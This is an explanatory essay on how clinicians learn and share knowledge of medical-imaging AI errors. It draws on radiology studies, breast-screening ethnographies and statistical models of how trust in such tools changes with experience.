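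The clinicians differed widely in how they used the same tool. Those with low or moderate confidence in their own diagnoses tended to use it more and more. They were reassured when it agreed with them, particularly at the end of a night shift, and when it disagreed, they went back to the images to find out which reading was wrong. In this way they learned its specific errors, for instance that it sometimes mistook old areas of dead tissue for fresh ones, and that certain shades of grey on the scan could cause it to make mistakes. More confident colleagues often judged the tool against their own diagnoses. When it agreed with them, they counted that in its favour, and when it disagreed, they quickly overruled it. Another group, mostly very confident, saw no value in agreement, remembered the errors and wanted the department to drop the tool.

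So radiologists in the same department, using the same tool and presumably seeing much the same errors, described it differently. Nobody measured whose diagnoses were more accurate, and the interviews can't show whether confidence shaped how radiologists used the tool or the reverse. The interviews do suggest that errors are memorable. When radiologists recalled a particular patient, they mostly described a mistake by the software, but they spoke of agreement mostly in general terms.

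The software's agreement can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Earlier tests of the stroke software had put its sensitivity at around 50% and its specificity at 90–95%. Assume that those figures hold for whole scans and that the software's errors are independent of the radiologist's. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a fresh stroke, a negative result should lower her estimate only to about 6%, because the software misses half of all strokes. A positive result should raise it to about 43%, so a negative result deserves less weight than a positive one. Yet one of the German radiologists said that a quick look over the images was enough when they saw nothing critical and the software agreed.

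A more recent survey shows how much more radiologists can trust AI output when it agrees with them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely for a national US service, using software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. About half (50.8%) said they trusted the software's output when it agreed with their own interpretation, and two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

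Clinicians can decline to trust a conflicting output without ignoring it, and disagreement clearly affected some respondents, since 30.8% said that frequent false positives made them second-guess their decisions. But a radiologist who always sides with herself gives up most of what a second reader can offer. In the example of the 1,000 films, she and the software disagree on 132, and she is wrong on 36 of those, more than a quarter.

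Only four respondents (6.2%) said they scrutinised a scan less thoroughly when the software called it negative. Del Gaizo and colleagues caution that people may be reluctant to admit this, and that a survey cannot show what they do in practice. A radiologist who looks less carefully at scans the software calls negative will also overlook more of its misses, so looking less carefully will seem safer to her.

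### The weight of false alarms

False positives dominated the respondents' experience. Only 18.5% agreed that these were rare enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% said that the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. In optional comments, 22 people mentioned false positives and 4 mentioned missed bleeds. They blamed calcium in the membrane between the two halves of the brain, streaks on the image, patient movement and artefacts next to the skull, all of which a user can learn to recognise.

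The respondents were less able to judge how often the tool missed bleeds. The 43.1% who agreed that it rarely missed clinically important ones could draw only on bleeds that they or somebody else had found. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) also used radiologists' reports as the standard in an earlier evaluation of the same tool, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*. They excluded from the accuracy figures the 5.5% of scans on which the tool returned an error instead of a result. The radiologists still had to read those scans, so even a sound accuracy figure may not match a user's impression of how often the tool fails.

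In a hypothetical month, a radiologist reads 600 chest films, roughly what the Thai radiologists would read in 20 working days at their average daily rate. An abnormality is present on 5% of the films, and the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* cites a review that gives a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% for chest X-ray systems.

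| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal films | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Normal films | 57 | 513 | 570 |
| Total | 84 | 516 | 600 |

She meets 57 false positives in the month, nearly three every working day, and they make up 68% of all the marks. The software also misses 3 abnormal films, which are among the 516 it left unmarked. To find all three, she must read every unmarked film as carefully as if she had no software. By the end of the month, she could know the false positives thoroughly and still have no idea what kind of abnormality the software misses.

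The share of marks that are false depends on how common the disease is as well as on the software:

false share = (1 − *P*)(1 − specificity) / [(1 − *P*)(1 − specificity) + *P* × sensitivity],

where *P* is the prevalence, the share of films that are abnormal. If half the films were abnormal, as they might be in a test set, the same software would produce only one false mark in ten. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on performance measures, gives a similar example. A lung-clot detector with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity sounds adequate, but where 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of its alerts are false.

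A manufacturer's figures can lead users to expect quite different results from those they get. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency department that tried software for detecting blocked brain arteries in September 2021. In under four weeks, 48 patients were scanned and 2 had a blockage. The software found both, with a specificity of 92%, but two-thirds of its alerts were false. The manufacturer had reported that 95–98% of alerts were correct, but in groups of patients where roughly half had a blockage, compared with 4.1% at this hospital. The radiologists judged the software inaccurate, and the hospital stopped using it.

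Scaringi and colleagues attribute this to a cognitive bias, the "accuracy paradox", in which people think an accurate system is inaccurate because most of its alerts are false. That seems a little hard on the radiologists. They were right that most alerts were false, which is what a person needs to know when an alert comes up. Their mistake, if they made one, was to conclude that the software was worse than advertised. They also couldn't have learned much about how often it missed blockages, because software that finds only half of all blockages would still find both blockages in a sample of two a quarter of the time.

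### Interrupted experience

To learn from cases, users must also keep looking at the output and stay long enough to see it often. Neither was certain at the large public hospital in Brisbane where Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, followed the introduction of software that highlights possible abnormalities on chest CT scans. They held 43 interviews with radiologists, trainees and radiographers before, during and after the rollout, and analysed them with the NASSS framework, a scheme for studying why health technologies spread or fail.

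Users encountered false positives early. One consultant complained that the software had circled faeces in the bowel. A year after the rollout, some were using it as a second check after their own reading. Others had largely stopped looking at its output, including a consultant who called it clutter and said, "I usually ignore it." Naicker and colleagues conclude that the early problems continued to limit use even after technical improvements. Users who ignore the output cannot notice these improvements, so their understanding of its errors stays as it was when they stopped looking.

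The output also appeared irregularly. One trainee said that the extra images were not always there and that their order varied between scanners. A consultant held back reports for hours in case results arrived late. A user who sees the output on some scans and forgets to look for it on others gets an incomplete record of its errors. Before the rollout, a consultant had said there was no known way to report problems with the department's digital systems, so users could not count on anyone else to keep that record.

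Trainees and other staff rotated through the department, and many used the software only intermittently, which Naicker and colleagues say limited cumulative learning. Their study also has little continuity, because they interviewed only nine people at more than one stage. It therefore shows changes in the department's opinion more clearly than changes in any one person's account.

### How long a rare error takes to learn

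Even a radiologist who looks at every output for years will rarely see some kinds of case. In the invented month, 30 films were abnormal. If one subtype of disease makes up 1% of abnormalities, she will see it about 3.6 times a year. If the software misses one in ten of these, it will miss one about every two years and nine months. A trainee who spends three months in the department has about a 41% chance of never seeing the subtype.

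She might still want to know whether the software is safe for this subtype, meaning that it errs on fewer than 1% of such cases. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three. If a system handles *n* cases without an error, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. The rule follows from asking how high the error rate *p* could be before a run of *n* correct cases became implausible:

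(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

To show that the error rate is below 1%, she would need about 300 cases without an error, which would take about 83 years at 3.6 cases a year. With one error, she would need about 475 cases, or 132 years. The calculation also assumes that she learns the true diagnosis every time and that nobody changes the software in the meantime.

For common features the wait is much shorter. If 15% of films show a nipple shadow or an ECG lead, she sees 90 of them a month and reaches 300 in a little over three months. She can also detect bad performance sooner than she can confirm good performance. If the software missed the first four cases of the rare subtype, she could be 95% confident after little more than a year that it misses at least 47% of them. But she would have to find all four lesions herself or hear about them from somebody who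 did.

Small differences in error rate are hard to see even when the cases are common. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that an emergency department's software was more sensitive in patients with neurological symptoms, more specific in patients with injuries, and somewhat less accurate on night shifts. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 normal scans a month at night, and the software's specificity on that shift is 85% instead of its usual 90%. She would see about 15 false alarms a month instead of 10. Even at 90% specificity, chance would produce 15 or more in about one month in fourteen, so she would have little reason to suspect the night shift unless she kept count over many months.

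Paying closer attention cannot make up for how few rare cases one radiologist sees. Ten radiologists reading at the same rate would see 36 cases of the rare subtype a year between them and reach 300 in a little over eight years, provided they told one another about every case.

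## How colleagues turn experience into a shared account

Colleagues are more likely to mention an odd mark that has just come up, or a mistake that annoyed them, than to tell one another about every case. A shared account grows out of these remarks. Someone notices what the software does and describes it to a colleague, often with a reason. The colleague tries the idea on her own films and may repeat it to a newcomer. By then it may be a rule of thumb, such as "ignore the marks along the edge", and few people may remember which films it came from.

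Ethnographers, who study people by watching them work, have described parts of this process in British breast screening, where two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. From the late 1990s, researchers watched these readers use computer-aided detection software, which added "prompts", or marks on areas that might be abnormal. Those tools are much older than today's, so the studies are now more useful for how readers talked about the software's errors than for the errors they recorded.

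### Explaining an odd mark

Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2003), in *'Repairing' the Machine*, studied readers during the clinical trial of one such tool. The tool marked areas without giving reasons, and they argue that a reader therefore had to "repair" its output by working out what the marked feature was and whether it mattered to a radiologist.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, summarise this ethnographic work alongside their own statistics from the trial. The observers spent about a month in total with readers, in the trial and in everyday screening, and filmed them. Readers thought aloud, and the observers later reviewed the difficult cases with them. The readers wanted to know what each prompt meant. Sometimes they gave up ("I don't know why it's prompted that"). At other times they recognised a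 composite shadow, in which overlapping tissue looks like a lump, and explained why the tool had probably marked it and why it was harmless.

*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) quotes two remarks from these sessions. One reader, faced with a whole row of markers, said they were "all on innocent things… nothing to worry about there." Another, who thought the computer had marked an artefact, said "it's often along the edge of the film." A colleague could use the second remark on the next film because it gives a place, a kind of error and a rough frequency, while the first explains only the marks on one film.

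*Prompting in practice* (Hartswood, Procter and Williams, 1998), an earlier study at a Scottish screening centre, recorded more of these rules. Five radiologists read films from an archive of 2,002 cases, partly with the help of an experimental tool called PROMAM. The tool put false prompts for masses on 66% of cases and for clusters of tiny calcium deposits on 54%. One radiologist said that false prompts were obvious along the edge of the chest muscle, in the lower inner part of the breast and on calcified blood vessels. Another had begun to dismiss masses marked at the back of the breast. A third said that prompts at the bottom edge of the film came so often that the tool was "crying wolf". She sometimes gave that area only a quick glance, and she thought it would be awful if there were a lesion there one day.

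Alberdi and colleagues say that readers acquired a "biography" of the tool, meaning an informal model of it. Readers often remarked that they had expected a particular prompt. In *Suspicious Minds*, Slack, Procter and colleagues borrow the term "recipe knowledge" from the sociologist Alfred Schütz to describe what readers draw on to make sense of mammograms. The term also suits readers' rules about prompts, which are easy to pass on because a person can follow them without knowing why they work. For example, a reader can discount a mark at the edge of a film without understanding the algorithm.

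The trial readers, however, worked alone and talked to a researcher. Alberdi and colleagues point out that everyday screening is collaborative and that group discussion often settles the decision. The recorded remarks are good evidence that readers can put their knowledge of a tool into words, but weaker evidence that they pass it on. Some readers may have explained marks only because a researcher had asked them to think aloud.

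### Passing it on at work

Procter and colleagues distinguish three ways that people account for their actions. A formal account, such as a set of minutes, reads the same for everyone. A speaker fits a situated account to a particular listener and moment, and can rephrase it if the listener looks puzzled. Natural accountability needs no explanation, because colleagues share enough background to see why someone acted as they did.

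A warning to a newcomer is an account tied to the case at hand. The radiologist with the nipple rule might point to a mark on the screen and tell a new trainee, "It always does that, look at the other side." If the trainee has never noticed that nipples cast shadows, the radiologist can explain that too. After a few weeks neither of them will mention the marks, because both know why the other skips them. They then fully share the knowledge, but someone who joins the department later will not hear it unless he asks.

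Written records in breast screening contain little about the software's habits. Procter and colleagues describe a paper form on which the radiographer, who takes the films, notes features such as moles or a cyst. The first radiologist enters a decision and a brief comment, such as "new". The second radiologist can see this before adding a final comment, which in one example attributed a feature to hormone replacement therapy. A word or two is enough because the radiologists have similar training. The comments in these examples concern the woman and her films, so colleagues would probably have to tell each other about the software's habits aloud.

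The tool that Procter and colleagues describe was meant to replace the first of the two radiologists. They object that a marked-up film is a poor substitute for a colleague's report, because a colleague reports only what another radiologist would find relevant, while the tool leaves the remaining reader to sort through everything it marks. Replacing a reader would probably also slow the growth of a shared account, because only one person would see the marks on each film and she would have nobody to discuss them with.

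Procter and colleagues also observed larger meetings, at which teams of breast cancer specialists plan treatment. The clinician responsible for a patient gives a short history, the radiologist describes the images, which everyone can see on a screen, and the pathologist reports what the tissue showed. Surprising results can provoke debate. Mostly the same people attend each time. The nurses cannot read a mammogram as a radiologist can, but they learn what a competent reading looks like and notice when something is out of place.

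A meeting like this would be a good place to learn about a detection tool, because the radiologist's reading and the pathologist's result come up within minutes of each other. If the tool had missed the tumour, a dozen people could hear about it at once. But the discussions that Procter and colleagues report were about patients and their treatment, not a detection tool's errors. The meetings also cover only patients who have reached the clinic, so they leave out cancers that both the radiologist and the tool have missed.

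Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2002), in *Performance management in breast screening*, found that breast-screening readers at different centres had developed habits of interacting with one another that helped keep their performance within acceptable levels. A department could presumably use the same habits to keep track of its software.

A shared account may apply only where the colleagues who developed it work. For *Invisible to Machines*, Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024) studied two deep-learning tools that detect abnormalities on medical images, mainly chest X-rays and mammograms. Over 18 months in 2019 and 2020, they interviewed radiologists ranging from resident doctors to heads of department, and watched some of them at work. The paper calls reading an image "vision work", which includes deciding whether the tool's output is accurate. It uses this term instead of the older "professional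 vision" partly because a way of seeing can belong to one hospital or department rather than the whole profession.

They also stress how much radiologists use information the tools lack, such as the circumstances surrounding a visible anomaly and unwritten knowledge of how to act on it. A rule about the software's errors can depend on such information without mentioning it. For example, "Ignore the marks on the left edge" may be good advice in a department whose one X-ray machine leaves a bright strip there, but a radiologist who takes the rule to another hospital might not know that it was based on that machine.

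### Whose opinion counts

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich for *From resistance to reliance*. All had used AI in clinical work or research. Ten said that colleagues' opinions influenced their trust in AI, particularly when respected peers or people they knew personally had had good experiences with it. Eleven mentioned peer-reviewed evidence of performance, and the institution behind the system came up in 16 interviews.

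These counts show how many people mentioned each influence, not how strong it was. The sample was also unusual, since seven of the 18 had helped train, test or develop algorithms. Radiologists with less experience of algorithms might rely more on colleagues or distrust algorithms altogether.

A peer's reputation is a reasonable guide to whether she reads films well, but a poor one to how many relevant cases she has seen the software handle. An admired chest radiologist who has used a tool for two weeks knows little about its rare errors. Reports of good experiences also tend to include little detail. A listener who hears "It's been great for lung clots" may trust the software more without learning which clots it misses. In Lee and See's terms, her level of trust would change without its resolution improving.

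### What pooling adds

Pooling experience can help a lot with rare errors. In the earlier example of the rare disease subtype, ten radiologists together would see between three and four misses a year, so a department that discussed them could learn of the problem long before most of its members had encountered it.

The PROMAM study gives some evidence that users' observations are worth collecting. The developers had taught the five radiologists how the algorithm worked and shown them examples of the errors to expect, but the radiologists still discovered kinds of false prompt that the training had left out. Hartswood and colleagues expected radiologists to become the experts on the tool's behaviour as they gained experience, and suggested giving them software for adding their own cases to the training material. They did not test whether the five radiologists would have known more by pooling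 their observations.

Clinicians rarely tell colleagues about the cases the software got right. Their stories can therefore alert a department to a weakness but can't show that the software is safe, which would take a long run of correct cases.

The missing successes also affect how much a single story should count. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 5% chance that the software has a weak spot for nodules behind the heart. If it has, it misses half of them, and otherwise it misses 10%. She asks a colleague about the last such nodule he saw, and he says the software missed it. A miss is five times as likely if the weak spot exists, so her estimate should rise from 5% to about 21%. If she asks several colleagues about one nodule each and *k* of them all report a miss, the odds of a weak spot become

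(1/19) × 5ᵏ.

Three separate misses give odds of about 6.6 to 1, or a probability of 87%. But if all three colleagues are talking about the same patient, she has heard of only one miss and should stay at 21%. She can't tell which is the case unless she asks which patient each colleague means.

She will usually hear about a miss without asking. If the department sees 36 of these nodules a year and somebody mentions every miss, she will hear of at least one in about 98% of years even if there is no weak spot, so a single story should hardly change her mind. She needs to know how many of the 36 were missed, since about 4 would be normal and about 18 would mean a weak spot. The more cases her colleagues see, the less she can learn from one story unless somebody also keeps count.

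### Agreement that is not independent

None of the ethnographies followed a story from person to person, so there is no direct evidence of clinicians counting the same error several times. But they contain evidence that colleagues' observations can depend on one another. A PROMAM reader said she immediately becomes more suspicious when another radiologist points out what worries them on a mammogram. She was comparing this with the effect of a prompt, but a warning about the software could work similarly. A radiologist who has just heard that the tool is poor at nodules behind the heart will probably look harder there, find more of its misses and feel that she has confirmed the warning.

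People can also agree because they had the same training. In the PROMAM training, readers learned that a prompt's position could help them recognise certain false prompts, such as film artefacts. When a reader later said that she could dismiss prompts at the edge of the film, she was partly repeating what the developers had taught her. Agreement among readers who had the same training is therefore weaker evidence than if each had worked it out separately.

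Similar training and similar films can also lead people to the same mistake. Alberdi and colleagues found that more than 60% of the readers in the trial got some cancers wrong. A department could ask several more radiologists about a cancer like that and get the same wrong answer from most of them. If the tool had marked it correctly, they might all remember the mark as a false alarm. Individual readers in the trial did dismiss some correct prompts as false.

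Readers also came to treat the absence of a prompt as reassuring. This was reasonable, since most mammograms carried prompts and those without them were usually normal. Alberdi and colleagues then tested readers on a set of films that included many cancers the tool had missed. Twenty readers who saw the tool's output detected 61% of the 24 cancers in the analysis, while 19 comparable readers without it detected 73%. The gap was especially large for cancers on films with no prompts.

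The readers probably didn't learn this habit from one another, because they read alone in the trial. Unmarked cancers were rare in each reader's experience, which led them all to the same belief. If they had compared notes, they would have found that they agreed, and might have become more confident on the films where the belief was least reliable.

### Memorable errors and mistaken explanations

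Striking errors probably spread further among colleagues than typical ones, and departments probably overestimate how common the striking ones are. A bladder contour drawn on the spine makes a better story than a spinal cord outline that stops a few slices early, although a reviewer is more likely to overlook the gap in the cord. The evidence for this is indirect. The German radiologists who used stroke software remembered individual patients mostly because of the software's mistakes, but people may not repeat everything they remember.

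Radiologists interviewed in Amsterdam and Zurich partly contradicted this, saying that colleagues' good experiences were especially influential. Both findings could be true if people share satisfaction as a general opinion and complaints as stories about particular cases. A newcomer might then hear that the software is excellent and that it once did something absurd, but learn nothing about its ordinary errors.

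Explanations can also mislead. Before the 1998 study, Hartswood and colleagues had found that PROMAM's users assumed it interpreted images with about as much sophistication as they did. One radiologist was confused when it marked only one or two places in a breast with harmless calcium deposits throughout. A colleague who marked only those places would presumably have done so because they looked worse than the rest, but PROMAM marked them because of its rules for grouping deposits into clusters. The explanation "It picks out the worst ones" would have sounded convincing, and anyone who believed it might have looked less carefully at the unmarked deposits.

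Procter and colleagues argue that readers' biographies of a tool are likely to be "partial and inaccurate". Radiologists can draw on the physics of X-rays and the anatomy of the breast to explain a feature on a mammogram, but to explain a prompt they have only their memory of earlier prompts. The argument is persuasive, but Procter and colleagues did not compare readers' beliefs with a record of the tool's errors, so it is unknown what share of these explanations was wrong.

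Some prompts also look random to readers. One reader studied by Hartswood and colleagues thought she could predict the prompts about half the time, while the rest came "out of the blue". Readers who want a reason for such prompts can easily invent one.

Some knowledge of how the software works could help people reject bad explanations. Hartswood and colleagues wanted radiologists and developers to stay in close contact so that users' observations would stay grounded in how the system functions. The radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich made a similar but more modest request. Half of them mentioned transparency, and many wanted to understand the software as they understand CT or MRI scanners, well enough to recognise when something has gone wrong. Even a radiologist who knew only that PROMAM looked for clusters could have rejected the theory that it picked out the worst deposits.

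### When experienced staff leave

Rouncefield, Procter and Tolmie (2022), in *Trust, Professional Vision and Diagnostic Work*, interviewed pathologists who look for cancer in tissue samples. One gave an example of what experienced staff know, though it doesn't involve AI. Surgeons often seal blood vessels with heat, which shrivels the edge of the sample and makes the cell nuclei there look dark and distorted. The pathologist recognises the burn from its position and moves on, but said a junior colleague might worry about it. If detection software flagged burnt edges, a junior colleague working alone might worry even more.

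The same pathologist explained why little of this knowledge reaches the written record. Trainees describe all the features they considered, but experienced pathologists "cut to the chase" and leave out anything they could quickly dismiss, unless the case was difficult. If radiologists treat false marks in the same way, a report on a film with three marks on ECG leads will read the same as a report on a film with none. When a radiologist leaves, the department will then have little record of what she knew about the software, even if it has thousands of her reports.

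None of these studies followed a department after an experienced reader had left, so we don't know how much a department loses in this way. The loss probably depends on how common the error is. A new radiologist can quickly learn that the software falsely marks nipple shadows and ECG leads. For the rare subtype in the earlier example, a trainee on a three-month placement has only about a 9% chance of being there when the software misses a case she could learn from.

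If a fifth of a department's staff leave each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, about half of the people who saw a particular error will have left after three years. The rule they made from it may still be in use, but their successors may not know whether it was based on 4 films or 400, or what the exceptions were, which will make it hard to tell when the rule no longer applies. Departures can also help, since a false belief may disappear when the only person who held it leaves.

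Newcomers can rebuild part of the account if they can judge the software's output for themselves. Two of the radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues feared that residents who train with AI would not develop that ability. One compared them to people who have only learned to drive automatic cars, and said they would never get the feel for normal and abnormal that comes from reading hundreds of cases unaided. Such residents would depend more on what their colleagues told them about the software, and would be less able to notice when it was wrong.

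## How the account changes trust

A clinician who has watched a system for months, and has heard what her colleagues think of it, comes to expect a certain amount from its next output. Some models of trust describe the step from past cases to this expectation with a short formula. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a version of it to predict people's trust in a set of drones from the drones' record of successes and failures and a few of each person's own ratings. If every success and every error counts equally, the formula is

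expected reliability = (*a* + successes) / (*a* + *b* + trials).

The numbers *a* and *b* describe what the clinician expected before the first case, as if she had already seen the system succeed *a* times and fail *b* times. If both are 1, her estimate of the chance that an output is correct starts at 1/2. One correct output raises it to 2/3, and an error after that lowers it back to 1/2. After 100 outputs, these starting values hardly matter, and her estimate is close to the share of outputs that were correct.

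The formula gives the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each reliability between 0 and 1 is. The curve narrows as cases accumulate, so it also represents how sure she is. Guo and Yang use the average to predict a person's trust.

### One tally or two

Suppose a radiologist has checked 100 outputs from a detection tool. The tool was wrong on 2 of the 90 outputs in ordinary parts of the image and 8 of the 10 at the edge. She starts with *a* = *b* = 1.

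| Tally | Right | Wrong | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs together | 90 | 10 | 91/102 = 0.89 |
| Ordinary areas only | 88 | 2 | 89/92 = 0.97 |
| Image edge only | 2 | 8 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

With a single tally, she expects 89% of outputs to be right, which is close to the overall average but too low for ordinary areas and too high at the edge. With two tallies from the same films, she expects 97% in ordinary areas and 25% at the edge. The formula calculates these expectations but doesn't determine which cases to group together. She groups them using her informal model, so her trust can differ only between the kinds of cases that model distinguishes.

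The categories she uses affect which outputs she checks. Suppose she accepts outputs that she expects to be right at least 80% of the time. With a single tally, she overtrusts the system and accepts everything, including about 10 wrong outputs in the next 100. With two tallies, she checks the 10 edge outputs and lets through about 2 errors. If she requires 95% instead, she still checks only the 10 edge outputs with two tallies, but with a single tally she checks all 100, which wastes work on the other 90.

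A category helps only if it separates outputs that are more likely to be wrong from those that are less likely. If she kept separate tallies for mornings and afternoons, and each had 5 errors in 50, both would stand at 46/52, or 0.88, and the split would not help her decide which outputs to check. Categories can also be too narrow. If the only two outputs at the top edge of the image happened to be the two correct edge outputs, a separate tally for the top edge would be 3/4, or 0.75, from just two cases. Even the 0.25 for the whole edge is rough, since ten cases are compatible with any reliability from about 6% to 52%, but it is precise enough to justify checking edge outputs.

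She can start a second tally fairly early. If all reliabilities are equally plausible beforehand, the probability of a particular run of *s* successes and *f* errors is

*s*! *f*! / (*s* + *f* + 1)!

After 30 outputs, a clinician might have seen 1 error in 27 ordinary ones and 3 errors in 3 at the edge. This record is about 280 times as probable if the system has separate reliabilities for ordinary and edge outputs than if it has a single reliability for both. But she noticed the edge only because errors turned up there, and she might as easily have noticed a pattern in patients' ages or in the scanners. If 60 patterns had seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the edge rule would be only about 5 to 1. Those odds would be high enough to justify checking edge marks, but too low for her to tell the whole department that the matter is settled.

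The formula can also include what colleagues say. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams of people and robots, extends the Beta update to second-hand experience. A person compares a teammate's reported trust in a robot with her own and adjusts hers towards it. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully and as a single number, such as "about 90%", which would give a colleague no information about the edge.

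### How much an error counts

Under the formula, a single error can change trust much more than a single success. When the radiologist's expectation is 91/102, another correct output raises it by about 0.001, and an error lowers it by about 0.009. Errors are rare for a good system, so each one is more informative than a success. Vafa and colleagues found that people react more strongly to a language model's wrong answers than to its correct ones, but that difference is not by itself evidence of bias.

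Guo and Yang allow for a further asymmetry. In their model, each success adds an amount *u* to the count of successes and each failure adds an amount *v* to the count of failures. The simple formula is the case in which both are 1. If the system's true reliability is *r*, trust eventually settles at

*ru* / (*ru* + (1 − *r*)*v*).

This equals *r* only if *u* and *v* are the same. For most of their participants, *v* was larger. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with *u* = 20 and *v* = 50, and with those weights trust would settle as follows:

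| True reliability | Settled trust |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.48 |

More experience will not close these gaps. With these weights, a person's trust would settle at 0.90 only if the system were right about 96% of the time. Her rating is too low if it is meant as an estimate of how often the system is right, but it may be sensible if she rates the system lower because its errors do more harm than its successes do good. The model cannot be used to tell which she means.

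The ratings came from 39 people with an average age of 24. They steered four simulated drones with a joystick while searching the drones' images for threats, helped by automatic alerts that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials, and the model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guo and Yang also found three types of people: "Bayesian decision makers", who updated their trust much as the model predicts, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. A department's average trust could therefore describe few of its members.

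Some of an AI system's successes may do little to raise trust in it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant helped catch the mistake. The mistake lowered trust in the adviser, but the correction did not raise trust in the AI. The participants received advice and did not use the AI themselves, so they were more like patients than clinicians, and each dealt with the adviser only once. Still, a radiologist whose software catches a nodule she missed may remember her own lapse better than the software's success.

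### Confidently wrong answers

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied how long a loss of trust lasts. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence figure from what they believed was a question-answering system. The researchers had simulated the system, and they had invented the questions' premises so that nobody could look up the answers. For each question, participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. The researchers measured trust by the size of the bets.

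The control group saw confidence figures that were reliable throughout. The system was right about 70% of the time, and always right when its confidence was above 55%. A second group saw ten questions of this kind, then five that the system answered wrongly with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more like the first ten.

The five errors lowered the second group's bets by an estimated 1.4 cents. Its average bet was 5.4 cents up to the 40th question and 5.3 cents after it, compared with 6.6 and 6.8 cents in the control group. Participants' judgement recovered better than their willingness to bet. After the 40th question, they judged 90% of the answers correctly, compared with 92% in the control group. Anyone who read the confidence figures perfectly would have averaged about 91%. From the 19th question onwards, they earned 158 cents, compared with 207 cents in the control group.

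The Beta formula predicts part of this loss. A participant who kept a separate tally for answers with a confidence above 55% would have seen about five correct ones before the errors. Five wrong ones would then have lowered her expectation to 0.5. The next 24 or so such answers were all correct, which should have raised it to 0.83. Some distrust was still reasonable, since a system that has been confidently wrong five times may be so again. But contrary to the formula, the average bet did not rise as the correct answers accumulated.

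"Lasting" here is relative to sessions that averaged less than seven minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken these strong feelings. A clinician who sees a false "97%" may feel differently a few days later, or may have told colleagues about it by then.

One confident error lowered bets by 0.5 cents, which could have been chance, and three lowered them by 0.8 cents. Seven or nine errors lowered bets no more than five did, although earnings kept falling. Right answers shown with low confidence figures reduced bets less than confident errors did, but cost participants nearly as much money. Participants earned 4.2 cents a question afterwards, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the control group.

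In another experiment, the questions were either trivia or mathematics, and the confident errors occurred in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants kept partly separate tallies for the two types, but more than half of the loss of trust carried over to the type without the errors.

Some spillover makes sense, since the same people built both parts of the system and a fault in one may be a sign of a fault in the other. But these participants had an easy task, with two types of question, each labeled. A radiologist has to notice for herself that the software's confident errors concern nodules and not collapsed lungs, and until she does, she is likely to trust it less on both.

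### Easy errors and early ones

The formula weights every error equally, but people seem to give more weight to errors that a person would not have made. In two experiments on target detection, an automated aid made errors on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. Those who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less, and they also disagreed with it more on the difficult ones.

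A human colleague who misses the obvious will probably miss the subtle as well, but this inference is less sound for software. The chest CT software in Brisbane that circled faeces in the bowel might still have been good at finding small nodules. Easy errors also do not always do more damage than hard ones, as the diagram-generating experiment found no significant difference in use.

If easy errors do reduce trust more, clinicians will lose the most trust over the errors they are best able to correct. A mark on a nipple looks foolish, and the radiologist can dismiss it in a second, but a nodule that both the radiologist and the software miss does not reduce the radiologist's trust.

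The effect of early errors on trust depends on the strength of the clinician's first impression. The formula represents that impression by the starting values *a* and *b*, and their size matters as well as their ratio. A radiologist who starts with *a* = 9 and *b* = 1 and another who starts with *a* = 90 and *b* = 10 both expect 90% of outputs to be right. If half of the next ten outputs are wrong, the first radiologist's estimate drops to 70%, but the second's drops only to 86%. A manufacturer's brochure might produce the weaker expectation, and years with a similar product might produce the stronger one.

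The order of later cases does not affect the formula's final figure, so five errors in the first week count the same as five in the tenth. People who weigh early cases more heavily depart from the formula. Dhuliawala and colleagues cite earlier research that links this anchoring to the mental models people form and to how much they rely on a system. The errors in their own experiment always began at the eleventh question, so the experiment cannot show whether earlier errors would have done more harm.

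People also differ in how their initial trust changes with experience. One analysis of trust in automation sorted participants into a confident group and a sceptical one. The confident group began with more trust, lost it more slowly after the automation failed, and regained more of it.

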